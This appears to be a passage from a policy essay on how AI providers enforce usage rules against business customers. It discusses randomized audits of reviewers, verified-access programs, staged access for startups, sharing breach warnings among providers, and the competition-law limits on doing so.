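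Published results would still depend on how hard the provider looked for violations. An auditor could avoid this problem by giving reviewers case files that are identical except for the customer's size, which is assigned at random. If reviewers suspended 120 of 200 customers labelled small and 70 of 200 labelled large, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewers would have to believe that the cases were real, and the test would miss any customer whose case never reached them. It would still be more convincing than any total of banned accounts, and a provider could run it without revealing customers' names.

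### Checking customers before they get access

A provider can avoid some conflicts between enforcement and revenue by checking customers before it depends on their money. Under verified access, the provider blocks a risky use by default and allows it only for customers who have shown who they are and why they need it. Refusing an applicant is cheaper than suspending an established customer because the provider gives up only potential sales.

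Anthropic restricts some cybersecurity uses of its models because the skill that finds a weakness in software can help either to repair it or to exploit it. Security professionals can apply for access to these uses through its Cyber Verification Program. In a related project, Glasswing, Anthropic let its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations use an early Mythos model to find flaws in important software.

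New companies have the most trouble showing that they are legitimate. A large security firm can point to its clients and staff, while a three-person startup may have only a website and a plausible explanation. A provider that approved only well-known companies would protect its reputation but shut out honest newcomers. It could instead give a startup limited access, with user codes and closer monitoring, and expand that access after a few months without problems.

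Verification also can't show what a customer's users will do later. Anthropic has seen attackers steal or misuse business customers' credentials, and anyone who steals a key gets its owner's permissions. Approval should therefore expire, and it cannot replace monitoring. Verification isn't suited to most ordinary policy breaches either, because requiring every chatbot maker to prove its good intentions would mean returning to the reviews that OpenAI abandoned in 2022.

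### Warning other providers

None of these arrangements stops a startup from taking a dangerous product to another provider. Warning other providers could help, especially before the startup approaches them. Anthropic helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members share information about safety risks. In 2026, the Forum announced plans to include a broader range of outsiders. Warnings about individual products could build on its work, although a toymaker's breach of a usage policy is less serious than the threats such groups usually discuss.

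A useful warning would identify the product and the breach and include evidence that another provider could check. It would not need to include users' conversations, which may contain children's secrets or medical details. Even without them, a warning can raise privacy concerns, because a startup may be a single person. Jason Rohrer, who ran Project December almost alone, could reasonably have objected to companies he had never dealt with sharing a file about him.

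Sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that users appealed in early 2026. If it had immediately told other providers about all of those bans, they might have turned away thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. A provider should therefore confirm the breach before sending a warning, tell the startup what it has shared, and correct the warning if an appeal succeeds. Urgent cases, such as a toy that has sexual conversations with children, might justify sending the warning first and hearing the appeal afterwards.

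Competition law limits what providers can do together. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against dress manufacturers that had jointly refused to supply shops selling copied designs, even though the manufacturers argued that the copying was wrongful. An agreement among AI providers to cut off the same startup could face a similar challenge. But in 1925 the court had allowed cement makers to exchange information about builders who were fraudulently ordering more cement than their contracts covered. Providers would be safer sharing facts about a breach and separately deciding how to respond.

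European law may be stricter because so few companies sell leading models. In a 2006 case about a shared register of borrowers' debts, the EU's highest court held that such a system was generally compatible with competition law if, among other conditions, the market was not highly concentrated. Providers would probably need advice from regulators before they began, and they should exclude prices, sales and breaches of purely commercial terms from what they share. Otherwise a few large companies could use a warning system for dangerous toys to blacklist a startup that competes with them.

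Shared warnings would not reach developers who run open models on their own computers, as Rohrer did after OpenAI cut him off. They would work best with startups that need the strongest models, since only a few providers sell those.
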